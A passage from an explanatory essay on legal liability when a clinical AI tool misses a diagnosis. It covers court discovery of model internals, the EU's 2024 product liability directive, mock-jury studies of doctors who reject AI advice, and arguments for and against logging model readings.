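Another court's ruling could matter more. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* reports that the judge ordered an inspection and a full printout of the audit trail, but refused to let the plaintiff create a hypothetical test patient. The law firm explains that discovery is for learning facts that already exist. Rerunning the model on the dead man's exact text arguably recovers such a fact. Suppressing the reflux features, or changing his symptoms to see how the answer changes, looks more like inventing a test patient. A lawyer could reply that the federal rules expressly allow testing.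 If that argument failed, the family could get the reading of the model's internals but not the experiment needed to show that the model weighed the two diagnoses.

Judges sometimes refuse to order even an audit trail. In a 2025 decision published by the New York Courts, a trial judge declined to order one for the time being, although the plaintiffs alleged that some office visits had disappeared from later copies of the record. A family seeking a model's activations, which are less familiar and harder to interpret, would probably have to explain exactly what the activations could reveal.

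### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) would make the family's claim against the developer easier in the EU. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still cover earlier products, but an update that substantially modifies a tool makes it a new product.

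Member states also have to pass implementing laws. Until they do, an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had still not put its bill to parliament as of 4 December.

The Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning such as "always consult a doctor" cannot by itself make a defective product safe, so it would not protect the developer. A mistake by the doctor would not reduce what a liable developer owes the family.

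The company that trained the underlying model can be liable alongside the company that built the medical tool, if the model was a defective component. A hospital that built its own tool from an open model might count as a manufacturer. Courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so. A monitor that missed the dissection could therefore be defective itself.

Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this is a major change for many member states, which have had very limited disclosure rules. Under the Directive's preamble, evidence can include new documents that the defendant compiles from what is available. A readable list of the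 features in the stored reading seems to fit that description. It is less clear that a court could order new experiments on the model, and Freshfields, another law firm, finds the disclosure article's wording rather unclear in general.

The family normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

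- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which includes lacking a logging function that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm.

If the family establishes a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly for technical reasons, the family has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The European Parliament and Council mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

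Readable internals could weaken the presumption for complex cases, because a developer could argue that a family with a clear reading no longer faces excessive difficulty. That argument would be weak today because the reading does not show whether the model took dissection into account. The same reading might also help the family show that a defect was likely. If the methods improve, families would lose this presumption mainly where they could prove the defect anyway. The presumption for withheld evidence would become more useful to them because developers would have more evidence to disclose.

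Better readings could also narrow the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In most circumstances, a developer who proves this is not liable. It would be harder to argue if a published method revealed that the tool often left dissections unstated, although ordinary testing of the tool's answers should reveal the omissions too.

National law, not the Directive, governs negligence by doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October about whether to revive them.

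### Mock juries and doctors who disagree with AI

Regardless of the law, jurors may judge a doctor more harshly if she disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, including one who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the results of a later experiment that used a similar case with 282 people.

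| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| **Later experiment: AI found the bleed** | |
| The radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
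| The radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI result | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

The difference in the later experiment is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. It's also unclear whether the second look or the independent first one impressed jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes one of the researchers, Grayson Baird, who fears that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI and that patients will suffer anxiety and needless tests as a result.

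The effect was milder for treatment decisions. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested 2,000 US adults, and Tacconelli's team repeated the experiment with 2,808 people in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US participants rated accepting the advice 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31.

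When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, US ratings were 5.16 for accepting the advice and 5.03 for rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their test allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. That is larger than the 0.71-point gap they treat as meaningful for standard care. The evidence that doctors can safely reject unusual advice is therefore weaker than "statistically equivalent" suggests.

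In the case of the man with the dissection, these results suggest that a doctor who dismissed a visible flag would face a greater legal risk than one who had no AI. In every experiment, however, the doctor knew what the AI had found or recommended. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors react to a diagnosis that appeared only in a stored reading.

### Reasons to log and reasons not to

A record of readings could protect a careful doctor. If the log showed that she saw the dissection flag, measured the man's blood pressure in both arms, found no difference and wrote down why she did not order a scan, a jury could see that she took the warning seriously. The record could also help show who was at fault. If the tool produced a flag that the hospital's software failed to display, the doctor should not be blamed for ignoring it.

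But the same log would contain hundreds of dismissed flags, and in any lawsuit the one that proved right would look like a warning the doctor ignored. In the made-up example, a doctor who dismissed all 508 flags would be right about 500 patients and could be sued over the other 8. A hospital's lawyers might well advise against storing the readings, or against computing them at all. Still, *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on images.

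Logging may also change how doctors behave. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists 90 chest X-rays with AI results, and made 12 of the results deliberately wrong. The radiologists were led to believe that the hospital would keep the AI results in one session and delete them in another. When the AI raised a false alarm, they ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if they expected a record and 80.5% if they did not. When the AI missed a cancer, they also missed it 33.0% of the time if they expected a record and 26.7% if they did not, but this difference was not statistically significant.

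Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result seems legally safer. That is plausible, but the analysis included only five radiologists reading eight false alarms each, or 40 readings per session, so the 5.5-point gap amounts to about two readings. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over the experiment, so the effect in practice might be larger.

Developers face a similar choice. Reviewing readings from thousands of patients could reveal that the tool often leaves out dissections, which the developer could then fix. But once the developer knows about the problem, it has a clearer duty to warn, and its analysis may become evidence against it. A developer that never reviews the readings avoids creating that evidence, though a court may still decide that it should have known.

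### Possible remedies

A retention rule would remove the advantage of not keeping records. It need not require hospitals to store activations, which take up a great deal of space. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with 28 layers of 3,584 numbers and two bytes per number, storing the output of every layer takes

$$28 \times 3{,}584 \times 2 \approx 200{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, or about 400 megabytes for a case of 2,000 tokens. The text itself takes about 10 kilobytes. It makes more sense to require the hospital to keep the full input and output, the model version, and a record of what appeared on whose screen, and to require the developer to preserve the weights. The hospital should also keep any reading that it showed to a doctor or used to select cases for review.

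The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for liability claims. Under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, so ten years is a sensible period for keeping the weights and case records. Storing old weights costs little, but keeping them secure and runnable for that long would take some effort.

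Protected safety review would address the fear of self-incrimination. Many US states already shield doctors' peer-review discussions, and federal law protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. These protections generally do not cover the underlying records. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Is Metadata Privileged?* reports that a federal court in Illinois refused to treat audit trails as privileged peer review in a suit over a child's death after brain surgery.

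The same division would suit internal readings. A committee that examined a hundred past cases to find out why the tool missed dissections could keep its analysis confidential. The man's family could still obtain his text, the tool's answer and any flag his doctor saw. Protecting every reading would go too far, because a hospital could then hide an ignored warning by calling it safety research.

Hospitals and developers can also divide the risk by contract. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) notes that responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly assigned, and proposes a framework that sets out who does what throughout a system's life. A contract could require the developer to preserve old versions, announce updates and rerun a disputed case under supervision, and could state who pays if a flag is never displayed. Hospitals have good grounds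 to ask for such terms because provider groups have told the FDA that developers are best placed to evaluate these tools.

Under the EU Directive, no contract can limit what a liable company owes the injured person, although a small software firm can agree with the manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it. If a small firm supplied the reading tool under such an agreement, and the tool was a defective component that contributed to the man's death, his family could still sue the firm.
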